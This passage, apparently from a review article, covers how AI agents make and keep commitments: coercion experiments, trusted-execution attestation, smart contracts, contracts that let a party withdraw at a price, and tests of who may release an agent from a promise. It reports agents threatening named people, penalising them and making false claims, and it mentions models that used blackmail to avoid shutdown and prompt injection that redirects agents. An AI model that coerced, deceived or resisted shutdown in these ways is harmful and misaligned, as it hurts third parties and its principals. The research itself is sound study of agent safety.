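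The coercing agents also had tools for causing harm. With the scientific report, for example, an agent could file complaints against the reviewer over delays. It could also report the lead author, an early-career researcher whose tenure depended on the publication, to her research consortium. The reviewer received an alert when this happened, so it could see that the threats were real.

Agents made conditional threats against the reviewer in 54 per cent of the coercion runs and threatened harm to a named person in 40 per cent. They used a tool to impose some penalty in 65 per cent, and did so on at least two turns in 44 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never or almost never made them in these settings, and Sonnet refused to take part in 95 per cent of its runs.

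These agents clearly do impose losses on others, but they lost nothing by doing so and their instructions called for it, so the rates measure obedience more than any tendency to threaten. Smith and colleagues do cite earlier tests, set in fictional companies, in which models used blackmail to avoid being shut down.

Instructing the agent to coerce raised the approval rate by an average of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 18.9 for persuasion and 31.2 for deception. In the runs where the agent made threats and otherwise followed its instructions, the rise was about 15 points, but Smith and colleagues think this overstates the effect and that the true figure may be nearer 6. Even the smaller figures include some benefit from asking repeatedly, because a coercing agent could keep trying after a rejection, while a baseline run ended at the reviewer's first decision.

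The threats themselves probably changed few decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never threatened and Kimi K2.6 threatened in 98 per cent of its runs, yet both won approval 18 per cent of the time. Gemini and Grok threatened in every run and succeeded 13 and 12 per cent of the time. Many of the coercing agents also argued their case, and 42 per cent of the coercion runs contained a false claim. Coercion had no effect on the data-protection reviews, where the reviewer had the most discretion. It had its largest effect on the code reviews, although the reviewer had to ignore business pressure under the policy there. Persuasion also worked best on the code reviews, which again suggests that the arguments changed the decisions.

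The reviewers' explanations support the same conclusion. When they rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80 per cent of the time and said that it had no bearing on their assessment 77 per cent of the time. When they approved one, they never gave the threat as a reason. Smith and colleagues note that the arguments may instead have given reviewers a respectable excuse for giving in. People and governments also tend to deny that a threat has influenced them, so a reviewer's stated reasons cannot establish whether the threat worked.

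### Holding out over a meeting time

Smith and colleagues' fourth setting is closer to ordinary bargaining than one with a reviewer, which has rules to apply and little of its own to lose. Two assistants try to schedule a meeting for the people they represent. Each side's favourite hour clashes with an appointment the other side already has, and only one hour suits both. In the baseline runs, the assistants always agreed on a time, and it was almost always an acceptable compromise.

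In the coercion runs, one assistant could put a permanent negative review on the other person's professional record or report the other assistant for misconduct. Its instructions also forbade it to give up its preferred hour. An assistant in the persuasion runs had to hold out for that hour too, but could move for a good reason. The results depended heavily on the model under pressure:

| Model under pressure | Yielded to persuasion | No meeting after persuasion | Yielded to coercion | No meeting after coercion |
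|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 62% | 13% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47% | 23% | 79% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 19% | 73% | 26% |

Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini often yielded to an assistant that only refused to change its position. The extra yielding under coercion may come from the threats, the ban on compromise or both. Some of these runs contained no threats, because the two Claude models hardly ever made any here either.

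Smith and colleagues gave the coercing assistant 1 for getting its preferred hour, 0.5 for an acceptable compromise and 0 for an inconvenient hour or no meeting. A firm demand therefore beats the usual compromise only if the other side yields more than half the time. Firm demands averaged at least 0.79 against Gemma and 0.73 against GPT-5.4 mini, but at most 0.15 against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across all three models, coercing assistants averaged 0.54, barely more than the baseline of 0.51.

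### Never giving in

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never gave in to threats in the scheduling runs, although nobody had told it to resist them. As a reviewer, it sometimes added that approving a request under coercion would itself be a failure.

This is not yet good evidence that a model can hold to such a policy. Sonnet still yielded in 13 per cent of the scheduling runs. Smith and colleagues also mistakenly stopped the coercion runs after eight messages instead of twelve. Every run without an agreement was one they stopped at that point, so some refusals might not have lasted. Refusing is hardest when the other side is certain to carry out the threat and the target can still avoid the harm by giving in. In the lawsuit example, the target would then save 6 by giving in, so an agent that re-planned would pay.

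Refusing is also expensive when the threatener goes ahead anyway. Suppose ten agents would each demand 4 from a target that they expected to pay, for a total of 40. If the target is known to refuse, some agents may still threaten and sue, and each lawsuit costs the target 10. Refusing therefore saves the target money if fewer than four agents sue. With three lawsuits, the target loses 30 instead of 40, but the three agents also lose 9 between them. The lawsuits destroy 39 in total, whereas the payments would only have transferred money from the target to the agents.

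Threateners may go ahead because they do not know about the policy, do not believe it, or have bound themselves too. In the scheduling runs, the coercing assistants were bound in this way. They could not compromise however often Sonnet refused, so its refusals could not deter them, and most of the negotiations ended without a meeting. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, object that a commitment never to give in also harms the other player. They instead train models to respond to a harmless substitute threat as they would to the real one.

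Refusing to give in to a threat may also harm someone who had no say in the decision. The reviewers judged requests on their merits even when this put a named person's career at risk. That is probably right for a reviewer, because its approval would be worthless if anyone could get it by threatening a third person. An assistant negotiating on someone's behalf has less excuse for exposing that person to harm without asking them first.

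An agent that refuses to give in to threats must also be able to recognise them. One tool in the code-review setting let an agent record that the review was holding up a release, which could be pressure or ordinary record-keeping. A supplier that says it will stop deliveries unless the buyer pays its overdue bill is only giving a warning, and a buyer's agent that treated this as extortion would lose a good supplier. Refusing threats can also make an agent less willing to compromise. Sonnet proposed an hour that suited both sides in 94 per cent of the persuasion runs, but in only 27 per cent of the coercion runs. The coercing assistants would have had to reject the compromise, but an agent with more freedom might have accepted it.

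## Whether a counterpart can check what an agent will do later

A policy of refusing to give in to threats deters only those who know that the agent will keep to it, and a buyer pays in advance only if it expects the supplier to deliver. An agent's past behaviour is weak evidence that it will do either, because its operator can replace it between deals. Computer hardware can offer stronger evidence by proving to a stranger which program a machine is running.

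The proof relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that runs code the operator cannot alter unnoticed. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed proof of which code is running there. Ordinary digital credentials don't establish which code is running. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid identity while running a compromised model.

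### Proving a promise to deliver

Suppose the prepaid supplier wants to convince a buyer who has never dealt with it. It could proceed as follows:

1. The operator publishes the program that runs the agent, including its rules for handling money. Anyone can compute the program's hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint because changing even one character of the program produces a different string. If the model runs on the same machine, the fingerprint can also cover its weights and instructions.
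2. The operator starts the program in a trusted execution environment, and the hardware computes the fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The buyer's agent sends a random number and asks for an attestation. The hardware signs a document containing the fingerprint and that number, which shows that the document is new. The operator has no access to the signing key.
4. The buyer's agent checks the signature against a certificate from the chip maker or cloud company. It also compares the fingerprint with the one it computed from the published program.
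5. Inside the environment, the program creates the only key to an account. The buyer pays 10 into this account. The program passes the money on when the courier confirms delivery, and otherwise returns it after a week.

The supplier now gets 4 by delivering and 0 by not delivering, so it will deliver even if it re-plans after the buyer has paid. This depends mostly on the locked account. An attestation alone would show the buyer what is running now, but the operator could switch the machine off a minute later. With the account, the supplier gains nothing if the machine is switched off, but the buyer's money would be stuck where nobody can reach it. To prevent that, the refund rule has to run somewhere the operator can't switch off.

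### Smart contracts

A smart contract is such a rule, written as a program that all the computers in a blockchain network run, so no single operator can change or stop it. It can hold the buyer's 10 and return it on Friday unless it has received a delivery confirmation.

But a smart contract can act only on what someone has recorded on the network. If the buyer confirms deliveries, it can withhold confirmation to get the goods for free, and if the courier confirms them, both sides have to trust the courier. A smart contract can't enforce terms like "fresh ingredients" or "a fair effort" unless someone else judges whether they were met and reports the result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends smart contracts as commitment devices, along with named arbitrators and cancellation periods. These additions help an owner whose agent was tricked into a deal, but the counterpart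 can't fully rely on the deal until the cancellation period ends.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues that agents should prefer decentralised commitment devices to a single trusted mediator. A mediator that vouches for agents could take a bribe to misreport what one of them is running, and no single agent could prove it. Decentralised devices have already coordinated trading programs that had millions or even billions of dollars to gain by cheating.

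Although several of them work for blockchain organisations, Sun and colleagues are frank about the problems. The operators of the computers that put transactions in order can read them first and profit from what they see. If an agent commits to buying a token at up to 105 when the price is 100, an operator can buy first and resell to the agent for up to 105. The commitment holds, but revealing it lets the operator exploit the agent. Sun and colleagues therefore want researchers to test AI agents on these networks instead of assuming that commitment devices work perfectly.

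### Selling a secret that the buyer may have to forget

Trade in secrets shows what trusted execution environments add. A buyer won't pay for an invention it hasn't seen, but after seeing it, the buyer no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem decades ago. Suppose an invention would earn its inventor 40 but would earn a buyer 100. If the inventor reveals it, a buyer that re-plans will use it without paying, so the inventor keeps it secret and the two miss out on a joint gain of 60.

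Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose that the two sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment. The buyer gives its agent a spending limit. The inventor's agent then reveals the whole invention, and the agents negotiate. If both accept a price, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the inventor. If either declines, the program deletes the whole session. If they split the gain equally, the price is 70, so the inventor ends up with 70 instead of 40 and the buyer with 30 instead of nothing.

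The agents don't have to be perfect. The spending limit caps how much the buyer's agent can overpay if it is careless, and the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low. But a buyer could also use the limit to bargain hard. If the buyer gives its agent only 45, the agent can't be persuaded to pay 70, and the inventor still does better by accepting than by leaving. This is risky for a buyer that doesn't yet know what the invention is worth, because an inventor who could earn 50 alone would leave. The inventor can also insist on seeing the limit before revealing anything.

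The companies that run the hardware might steal a valuable secret. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting it among several providers, so that a certain number would have to collude to read it. In their model, fear of a penalty then protects the secret. Suppose each provider's tampering has a 20 per cent chance of leaving evidence, evidence against one exposes them all, and each loses $1 million if caught. One provider holding the whole secret would be tempted to steal it if it were worth more than $250,000. If three had to collude and share the proceeds, a secret worth up to about $2.9 million would be safe. An inventor with a more valuable secret could reveal only part of it.

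*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) generalises the idea with an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories and lets others see that it has done so. In one story, a spy sells a list of names to a foreign intelligence service. The service pays through an intermediary and inspects the list while holding the spy in custody. If it doesn't want the list, it must take the pill to get its money back. If it wants the list, it can make the spy take the pill so that he can't sell the names again.

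In another of their examples, forgetting takes the place of a promise. A shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days without knowing what the customer is willing to pay, which could be anything from $0 to $10. If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, he charges $3 and then raises the price to $6 for a customer who bought. Customers foresee this, so only those willing to pay at least $6 buy on the first day, and he earns $4.50 on average. A shopkeeper who forgets charges $5 each day and earns $5 on average. The shopkeeper who remembers would like to promise not to use what he learns, but he would re-plan once he learned it, whereas forgetting removes the information that would change his plan.

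Visible memory loss can also defeat threats that rely on reputation. A gang may kill a shop owner who offers too little, because later owners will hear of it and pay more. If the gang could see that all the owners had forgotten what it had done, it would gain nothing by killing.

For an AI agent, deletion replaces the pill. Deletion is credible only if nothing left the environment beforehand. Even then, the buyer learns that its agent saw the invention and declined to buy it, which could be useful information.

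### Whether language models respond to the proof

An inventor's agent has to believe that it is safe to talk, but a language model can't perceive what hardware it runs on, so it depends on text that someone puts in its context. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (March 2026), Bottazzi and Park tested how ten models respond to such text. Each model played an inventor's agent answering a buyer's question about ten inventions, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

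The prompt told the agent either that it was in a trusted execution environment or that it was not. In some runs with the first prompt, the agent could also call a tool that reported whether the attestation had succeeded.

| Model | Told it was not protected | Told it was protected | Attestation succeeded | Attestation failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |
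| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |

On average, an unsupported claim of protection raised disclosure by nearly half, and a successful attestation added almost nothing. The effect of a successful attestation varied widely by model, though, with seven models revealing more and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 revealing less. A failed attestation reduced disclosure in every model, by 40 to 99 per cent compared with the claim alone.

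The models were therefore good at noticing a warning but not at relying on reassurance, and selling a secret requires both. The scores may not measure only trust, since a model might hold back because it considers that good negotiating. Bottazzi and Park also did not use a real trusted execution environment, and the tool only returned "true" or "false". This matters less than it seems, because a model would see much the same text in a real system. But a swindler can write "true" as easily as any other assurance, which suggests that ordinary code should check the signature before the model receives the secret.

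### What knowing the code leaves open

An attestation can show that the agent a buyer is dealing with is the same one that somebody tested earlier. Without that assurance, the results of experiments on promises are of little use to a buyer, because the operator could have swapped the model since the test. But even the same language model may choose differently when it receives a message that the testers never tried. For example, an attested supplier may cancel a delivery after getting an email that claims the buyer is a known fraudster, and the attestation will remain valid. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, note that text planted in a document can redirect an agent's plan. The hardware would continue to run the agent as before.

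Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, designed a system to verify an agent's safety filter but not the agent itself. A developer runs a public filter in a trusted execution environment and loads a private agent afterwards. The hardware fingerprints only the filter. For each reply, it signs a document containing that fingerprint and a hash of the request and the reply, so a user can confirm that the reply passed through the filter. When the researchers altered the filter, the signed document or the reply, the check detected the change every time. This setup made replies about 25 to 38 per cent slower, and the machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1.

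Jin and colleagues stress that this is not a proof of safety. In their test, one of the filters missed 46 per cent of the unsafe content. The filter is also public, so a dishonest developer can look for harmful replies that get past it. The proof contains no fingerprint of the agent, so the developer could replace the agent every day without changing the proof. For example, a buyer would learn that a supplier's messages had passed a filter for offensive language, but not whether the supplier would deliver the goods.

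The operator also still controls everything outside the environment. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can prove an output came from a given agent, but not that the agent is independent of its operator. An operator can still delay an agent's outputs, suppress them or show only the ones it likes. For example, it could run ten copies of an attested investment adviser and publish the advice of whichever did best.

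An operator can also get around an attested agent's promise by running a second agent. If the attested agent promises not to sell a customer's data to competitors, the promise is worthless if the operator keeps another copy and has a different agent sell it. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting to what agents have done as well as which code they run, and comparing the actions of agents in the same computing cluster. This might catch two agents that divide a forbidden task between them, but not an agent running outside the cluster. An agent's promise about money or data is much more convincing if the agent holds the only key to it.

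Updates raise a different problem, because even fixing a spelling mistake in an agent's instructions changes the fingerprint, and counterparts then have to decide whether to trust the new version. If the operator can install updates while the agent still controls the account, it can install one that makes the agent keep the money. If nobody can install updates, a serious error will stay until the last contract ends. The agent could accept only updates that both sides have approved, but then the buyer could refuse a harmless one.

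Many agents send requests to a model run by a company such as OpenAI, and the attestation covers the code that sends the request but not the model that answers. Jin and colleagues' prototype works this way. Grigor and colleagues use an independent notary that helps set up the encrypted connection without being able to read it, and then signs a record of the exchange. This shows that the reply came from the company's server, but users still have to trust the company to run the model it names.

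Attestation also relies on hardware that can fail. It moves trust from the operator to the chip maker and often the cloud company, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in attestation hardware. A mathematical proof that a model ran correctly would avoid this dependence. But Grigor and colleagues estimate that producing one takes roughly 100 to 10,000 times as long as running the computation, so it is practical only for very small models.

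### Checking each action instead of the agent

If nobody can predict what a language model will choose, it may be better to attest a simpler program that controls what the model can do. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose putting an agent behind a checkpoint that both parties can inspect and attest. Before each action, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action complies with the contract. Checking a proof is easy, even if finding one is hard. The agent can re-plan any number of times, but the checkpoint blocks every action that lacks a proof.

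In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract allows at most €2,000 in bookings, only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or better, and disclosure of the passport to the consulate alone. A checkpoint blocks any action the agent can't prove is allowed, and it also holds the agency's separate €300 fee. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the booking is blocked. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and asking again doesn't help because the system records the first answer. Later, a fake email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the checkpoint blocks that too. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves this and collects the €300 without the family's approval. If that hasn't happened within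 30 days, the family gets the €300 back.

Unlike a smart contract, the checkpoint can govern emails and hotel bookings as well as money on a blockchain. But it still relies on judgement. A language model chosen in advance rates the hotels, and its rating counts as true even when it is wrong. The guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does. Ciliberto and colleagues add that enforcement can't fix a contract whose terms are wrong.

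This arrangement is better at stopping an agent than at making it act. An agent that does nothing violates none of the limits on hotels, spending or the passport. If it books two nights and then gives up, the family recovers the fee but may still have to pay for two hotels. This hardly matters in the case of the prepaid supplier, because the buyer's money stays locked until the goods arrive. But when a half-finished job costs the client more than the fee, the client still needs either an agent that prefers to finish or a deposit large enough to cover the loss.

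### How well advanced AI systems could commit

Writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict involving AI systems, Leskelä considers whether much more capable systems could do better. She looks for a method that works for many kinds of promise, doesn't depend on one way of building AI, and takes less to use than the agents gain from the deals it makes possible. None of her candidates clearly meets all three requirements.

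An arbitrator with far more computing power than the agents might be able to judge whether they mean what they promise. The agents could build it together so that none could secretly bias it. It might have to be enormously more capable than they are, since humans can't predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain, and researchers still mostly can't explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. The arbitrator might take more resources than the agents would gain from being able to trust each other.

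Advanced systems might also redesign themselves to be easier to understand. Leskelä therefore suggests that early systems could be poor at commitment even if they surpass humans in other ways, and that their successors could be much better. But before becoming transparent, a system could have arranged something elsewhere that undoes its promise, much as an operator can run a second agent. A long record of honesty is also limited evidence if the stakes keep rising, because even an agent that intends to cheat later has reason to behave well while they are low.

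She concludes that each method has potentially serious drawbacks, although several used together might make up for one another's weaknesses. She also expects commitments to be harder to verify between some agents than between others. The proposals for attested agents work best when the promise concerns something that a program can hold or block.

### What is already in use

Trusted execution environments protect fingerprints and encryption keys on phones, and large cloud companies rent them out. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 technology managers, in which 18 per cent said their organisations already used this kind of protection in production and 57 per cent were piloting or testing it. These figures cover all uses, most of them unrelated to agents making promises. Smart contracts also control large sums of money.

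The combinations that would let an agent prove a commitment are mostly prototypes. Jin and colleagues ran their filter with a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram, and Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that takes about six seconds to make and prove each decision. Ciliberto and colleagues have published code and machine-checked proofs for a first version of their checkpoint, which handles one agent under one contract. The sale of secrets exists as an economic model and a simulated test. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a protocol for two agents to attest to each other before dealing, but *AI Identity* (2026) finds no widely used standard for recording what agents have done. Forough and colleagues consider several of the hardware components ready for limited use with agents, but find no established system that joins them together.

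Some companies already advertise autonomous agents that manage money. Grigor and colleagues reviewed seven platforms for such agents and found none that fully protects an agent from its operator. They also mention developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

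## How an agent can change its plan without breaking its word

An agent that can prove it will never change its plan may have to carry it out even when it no longer makes sense. Suppose a caterer's agent has bound itself to deliver lunch to an office every Friday, and the office closes. If nothing can stop the agent, it will keep buying ingredients and leaving food outside a locked door. Being bound to a threat that failed to deter is worse, because carrying it out usually hurts both sides.

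An agent that is free to re-plan at any time will keep a buyer's money and break its promise as soon as that pays better. Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this while still allowing some changes of plan. The agent can promise a probability instead of an outcome, agree in advance on a price for withdrawing, or let the other party release it from its promise. It can also reconsider only when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of.

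### Promising a probability

An agent usually controls its actions but not their outcomes, so Durfee and Singh argue in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (2015) that it should commit to its actions. By their definition, an agent keeps a probabilistic commitment if it follows a policy that had at least the promised chance of success when it made the commitment.

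Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, define such a commitment by a set of acceptable outcomes Φ, a deadline *T* and a probability *p*. The agent must follow a policy for which

Pr(outcome at time *T* is in Φ, given the starting situation) ≥ *p*.

If the agent is unsure what kind of environment it is in, this must hold in every environment it considers possible.

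In Durfee and Singh's main example, a robot can open a gate for a person by pressing a switch that works 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the robot has time for two tries, which gives it a 91 per cent chance of success, and it promises the person at least a 90 per cent chance that the gate will open. If both tries fail, the gate stays shut but the robot has kept its promise.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a crowd gathers between the tries and makes it unpleasant for the robot to stay. If the robot's policy is to leave then, its chance of opening the gate is only 70 + 30 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 88.9 per cent. By this definition, a robot following that policy breaks its promise even if the gate opens on the first try, because the policy's chance of success is too low.

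The robot may still change its plan in other ways. Zhang and colleagues give a method for doing this:

1. The agent looks for a plan that keeps the promised probability. Among these plans, it chooses the one with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the most it could fall short of what it would have earned had it known its environment from the start.
2. It follows the plan for a few steps and observes what happens.
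3. It calculates how likely the rest of the plan is to succeed from its present situation. This becomes the new minimum probability.
4. It looks for the best plan that meets the new minimum, given what it has learned, and returns to step 2.

After one failed try, the robot's required minimum chance of success falls from 90 to 70 per cent, because no plan could still achieve 90. Without any minimum, the robot could leave. With a minimum of 70, it has to make the second try, but it may use a different switch if that one works just as often and the robot can reach it in time. The agent always has a plan it is allowed to follow, because the one it was already following always meets the new minimum.

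Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an agent that could collect rewards in two places but had promised to be back in the first at the end. It did not know in advance how much reward some actions would bring. Over 13 steps, an agent that re-planned after every step fell at most 5 points short of what it could have earned with full knowledge. An agent whose plan ignored what it learned about the rewards could fall 22 points short. Both agents kept the promise, so re-planning did not harm the counterpart.

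An agent can also keep more options open by promising less than it could achieve. With time for two tries, one of Durfee and Singh's algorithms did best by promising a 75 per cent chance of opening the gate, although about 90 per cent was possible. The prepaid buyer would accept such a promise but would gain only 1.25 on average, compared with 3.5 at 90 per cent.

The promised probability can include the chance that the agent will decide the job is not worth doing. In another version of the example, the switch always works, but there is a 50 per cent chance that a crowd gathers. Going through the crowd would leave the robot about 4 worse off than turning back, while the open gate is worth only 3 to the person, so the robot does better to promise a 50 per cent chance of opening the gate and turn back if the crowd appears. That promise is more useful to the person than a promise to open the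 gate "unless something better comes up", because the person can decide whether a 50 per cent chance is worth waiting for.

The definition does not give the agent a reason to keep its promise. The algorithms follow the rule because their designers built it into the search for plans, and an agent that could drop the rule would face the usual temptation to break its promise.

Even if the agent is faithful, a commitment that gives only one probability for one deadline leaves the other side to guess what will happen before then. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023) show in *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments* that this uncertainty matters more for promises to keep something as it is than for promises to change something.

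Suppose a supplier promises a 90 per cent chance that its warehouse will open by noon. The buyer's driver can assume that it will open at noon, if at all. If it opens earlier, he may have missed a chance to save time, but the loss is limited. Now suppose the warehouse is already open and the supplier promises a 90 per cent chance that it will stay open until noon. It is unsafe for the driver to assume that any early closure will happen at once, even though this seems the most pessimistic assumption. If the warehouse is still open a few minutes later, he will conclude that it is certain to stay open until noon. He might then make his other deliveries first and find it shut at eleven.

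Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the buyer's loss for the first kind of promise and show that none of the strategies they consider gives a comparable limit for the second. They suggest adding details to the second kind, such as the chance that the condition still holds at several earlier times. This helps the buyer but leaves the supplier less freedom to re-plan. An agent that promises to keep a secret or hold a price open would face the same trade-off.

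### Paying to withdraw

A contract can also set a penalty that either side can pay the other to withdraw, as Sandholm and Lesser (2001) propose in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*. The alternative, listing every event that would cancel the deal, is often impractical. Unlike renegotiation, withdrawing this way doesn't require the other side's consent.

Suppose a supplier has time for one job this week. A buyer offers a job that would cost the supplier 6 and is worth 15 to the buyer. The buyer needs an answer today. There is a 50 per cent chance that another customer will appear tomorrow with a job that would earn the supplier a profit of 20, so the supplier earns 10 on average by waiting. A binding contract with the buyer would earn it at most 9, because the buyer will not pay more than 15. They therefore cannot agree on a binding contract.

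Now suppose they agree on a price of 12 and let the supplier withdraw by paying the buyer 3. If the other customer does not appear, the supplier does the job and gains 6. If the other customer appears, the supplier pays the 3 and keeps 17 of the profit from that customer. The supplier averages 11.5 instead of 10, and the buyer gets 3 either way.

The supplier will withdraw only for a job that earns it more than 9, the total gain from the buyer's job, so withdrawing always increases what the two sides earn together. If the penalty were only 1, the supplier would withdraw for a job that earned it 7.5, which would gain it 0.5 and cost the buyer 2. A penalty above 6 would make the supplier prefer to wait without a contract.

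Withdrawal becomes more complicated when both sides might want it. If the other side withdraws first, an agent is freed without paying a penalty and collects one instead, so each has a reason to wait. Suppose the supplier has to decide first and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the buyer will then withdraw. The supplier will now pay the penalty and leave only for a job that earns it more than 11. If it stays and the buyer keeps the contract, the supplier may have to do the contracted job even though the other job was worth more.

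*Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm, Sikka and Norden, 1999) presents methods for choosing the terms of such contracts that take this waiting into account. *Leveled-Commitment Contracting* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2002) shows that a right to withdraw can still raise both sides' expected payoffs and allow deals that a binding contract would rule out.

A binding contract is better when a missed delivery would be very costly. If the buyer would lose 50 without the part, a penalty of 3 would cover little of that loss. A penalty of 50 would cover all of it, but the supplier would never pay that much to withdraw for a profit of 20, and since it has no other reason to sign, it would reject the contract. Durfee and Singh object that the buyer usually cannot work out how likely the supplier is to withdraw, because it does not know what other offers the supplier may get.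 This matters less if the penalty covers the buyer's whole loss.

The right to withdraw still depends on enforcement. A supplier that has already received the buyer's 12 must return it and pay the 3, but without a deposit or a court it could keep the money. A threat isn't credible if withdrawing it costs less than carrying it out. The agent that threatened to sue, for example, would rather pay 2 to withdraw than lose 3 by suing.

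### Who can release an agent

Letting the counterpart release an agent from its commitment works for promises but, as Schelling pointed out, not for threats. If an office is closed and tells its caterer not to come, the caterer saves its ingredients and the office loses nothing it wanted. The caterer cannot use this as an excuse to cheat, because only the office can release it.

An agent then has to know who can release it from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, an experiment published in October 2026, calls the right to do so "standing". Standing belongs to the person who received the promise, anyone that person names to decide, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. A manager does not have it merely by outranking the person who received the promise.

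The researchers simulated a company chat channel. In each episode, a team member asked an assistant to do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room when the agenda was final, and the assistant promised to do it. Someone later cancelled the request. This could be the requester, a colleague the requester had put in charge, another colleague, a manager or a bot. In some episodes, the requester cancelled and then a colleague with no authority told the assistant to go ahead.

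The table shows what six models did when the operator had given them no policy on cancellations. The third column covers direct cancellations and hints from colleagues or bots without the authority to cancel.

| Model | Acted after a valid release | Dropped the promise on the wrong person's word, without asking | Resumed a cancelled promise on a colleague's word | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled |
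|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 18% | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 19% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 61% | 67% | 64% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 64% | 72% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 58% | 72% | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 8% | 17% |

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, two of the smaller models, often acknowledged a cancellation and then booked the room anyway a few messages later, apparently because they had lost track of the cancellation. The larger Qwen model and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely did this, but when a colleague with no right to cancel the job told them not to do it, they dropped it in 89 and 83 per cent of runs, respectively. Letting the small Qwen and Gemma models reason before answering made them behave more like the larger ones. They carried out fewer cancelled promises but more often obeyed people who had no right to cancel.

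Llama's high rate in the third column is misleading, because it dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them. Some of the other models' lapses came from one type of request, which was to post an announcement but didn't include the text. These models asked for the text instead of posting. The main results hold without those episodes.

GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at recognising doubtful cases. When a colleague only hinted that the room was no longer needed, it checked with the requester in 92 per cent of runs, but it never checked when the manager reported that the requester had cancelled.

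The researchers then tried several remedies. A one-paragraph policy explaining who could cancel a promise raised the share of episodes handled correctly from 50 to 81 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 35 to 63 per cent for the larger Qwen model. It did little to stop the smaller models from acting on cancelled promises. A reminder that stated only whom a promise had been made to could make this worse. With it, Gemma carried out 74 per cent of cancelled promises instead of 53, because the reminder kept listing the promise as open after the requester had cancelled it.

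Having the models keep a record of each promise and whether it was still in force helped more. With this record, Gemma carried out only 4 per cent of released promises, and the smaller Qwen model 6 per cent. But without a policy, the models also recorded cancellations by people who had no right to make them, in 42 to 85 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Luna handled 49 per cent of episodes correctly with the policy alone and 83 per cent with both the policy and the record, so an agent evidently needs to know the rule and remember what has happened.

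These results show how well the models understood promises, but not how they would act if tempted to break one. The models had nothing to gain by dropping a promise, and the researchers had written the promises for them. A supplier's agent that profits from cancelling might be quicker to accept a doubtful release. The definition of standing also suits an assistant serving a single team better than an agent bargaining with strangers. If the supplier's operator could authorise its own staff to release the agent, the buyer would have no protection. A promise to an outsider should bind the agent unless the outsider, or someone the outsider names, releases the agent from it.

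### Reconsidering after an unforeseen possibility

A promise can also go wrong because the agent failed to think of something. An updateless agent keeps to the policy that looked best at the outset. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what such an agent should do when it becomes aware of a possibility it hadn't considered. They worry that a commitment race could push advanced AI systems into becoming updateless before they have thought of everything that matters.

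A "closed-minded" agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan, though this is sometimes impossible, for instance if it has just learned of a rule that forbids the next step. An "open-minded" agent asks what it should have believed at the start if it had known of the possibility, and follows the policy that would have looked best at the start given those beliefs. It can't undo its earlier actions, so it considers only policies consistent with them.

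An agent may not reconsider a promise because of something it had already thought might happen. If a supplier promised a fixed price even though it thought its costs might rise, it may not reconsider when they do. It may reconsider if a new kind of tax is introduced that it had never imagined, though it might conclude that it would have made the same promise had it foreseen the tax.

Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Chicken. Alice's opponent can predict perfectly what she will do in any situation, and he moves first. She gets 0 if he swerves and she goes straight, −1 if he goes straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. At first she thinks that every opponent will swerve if he predicts she would go straight no matter what, so she adopts the policy of always going straight.

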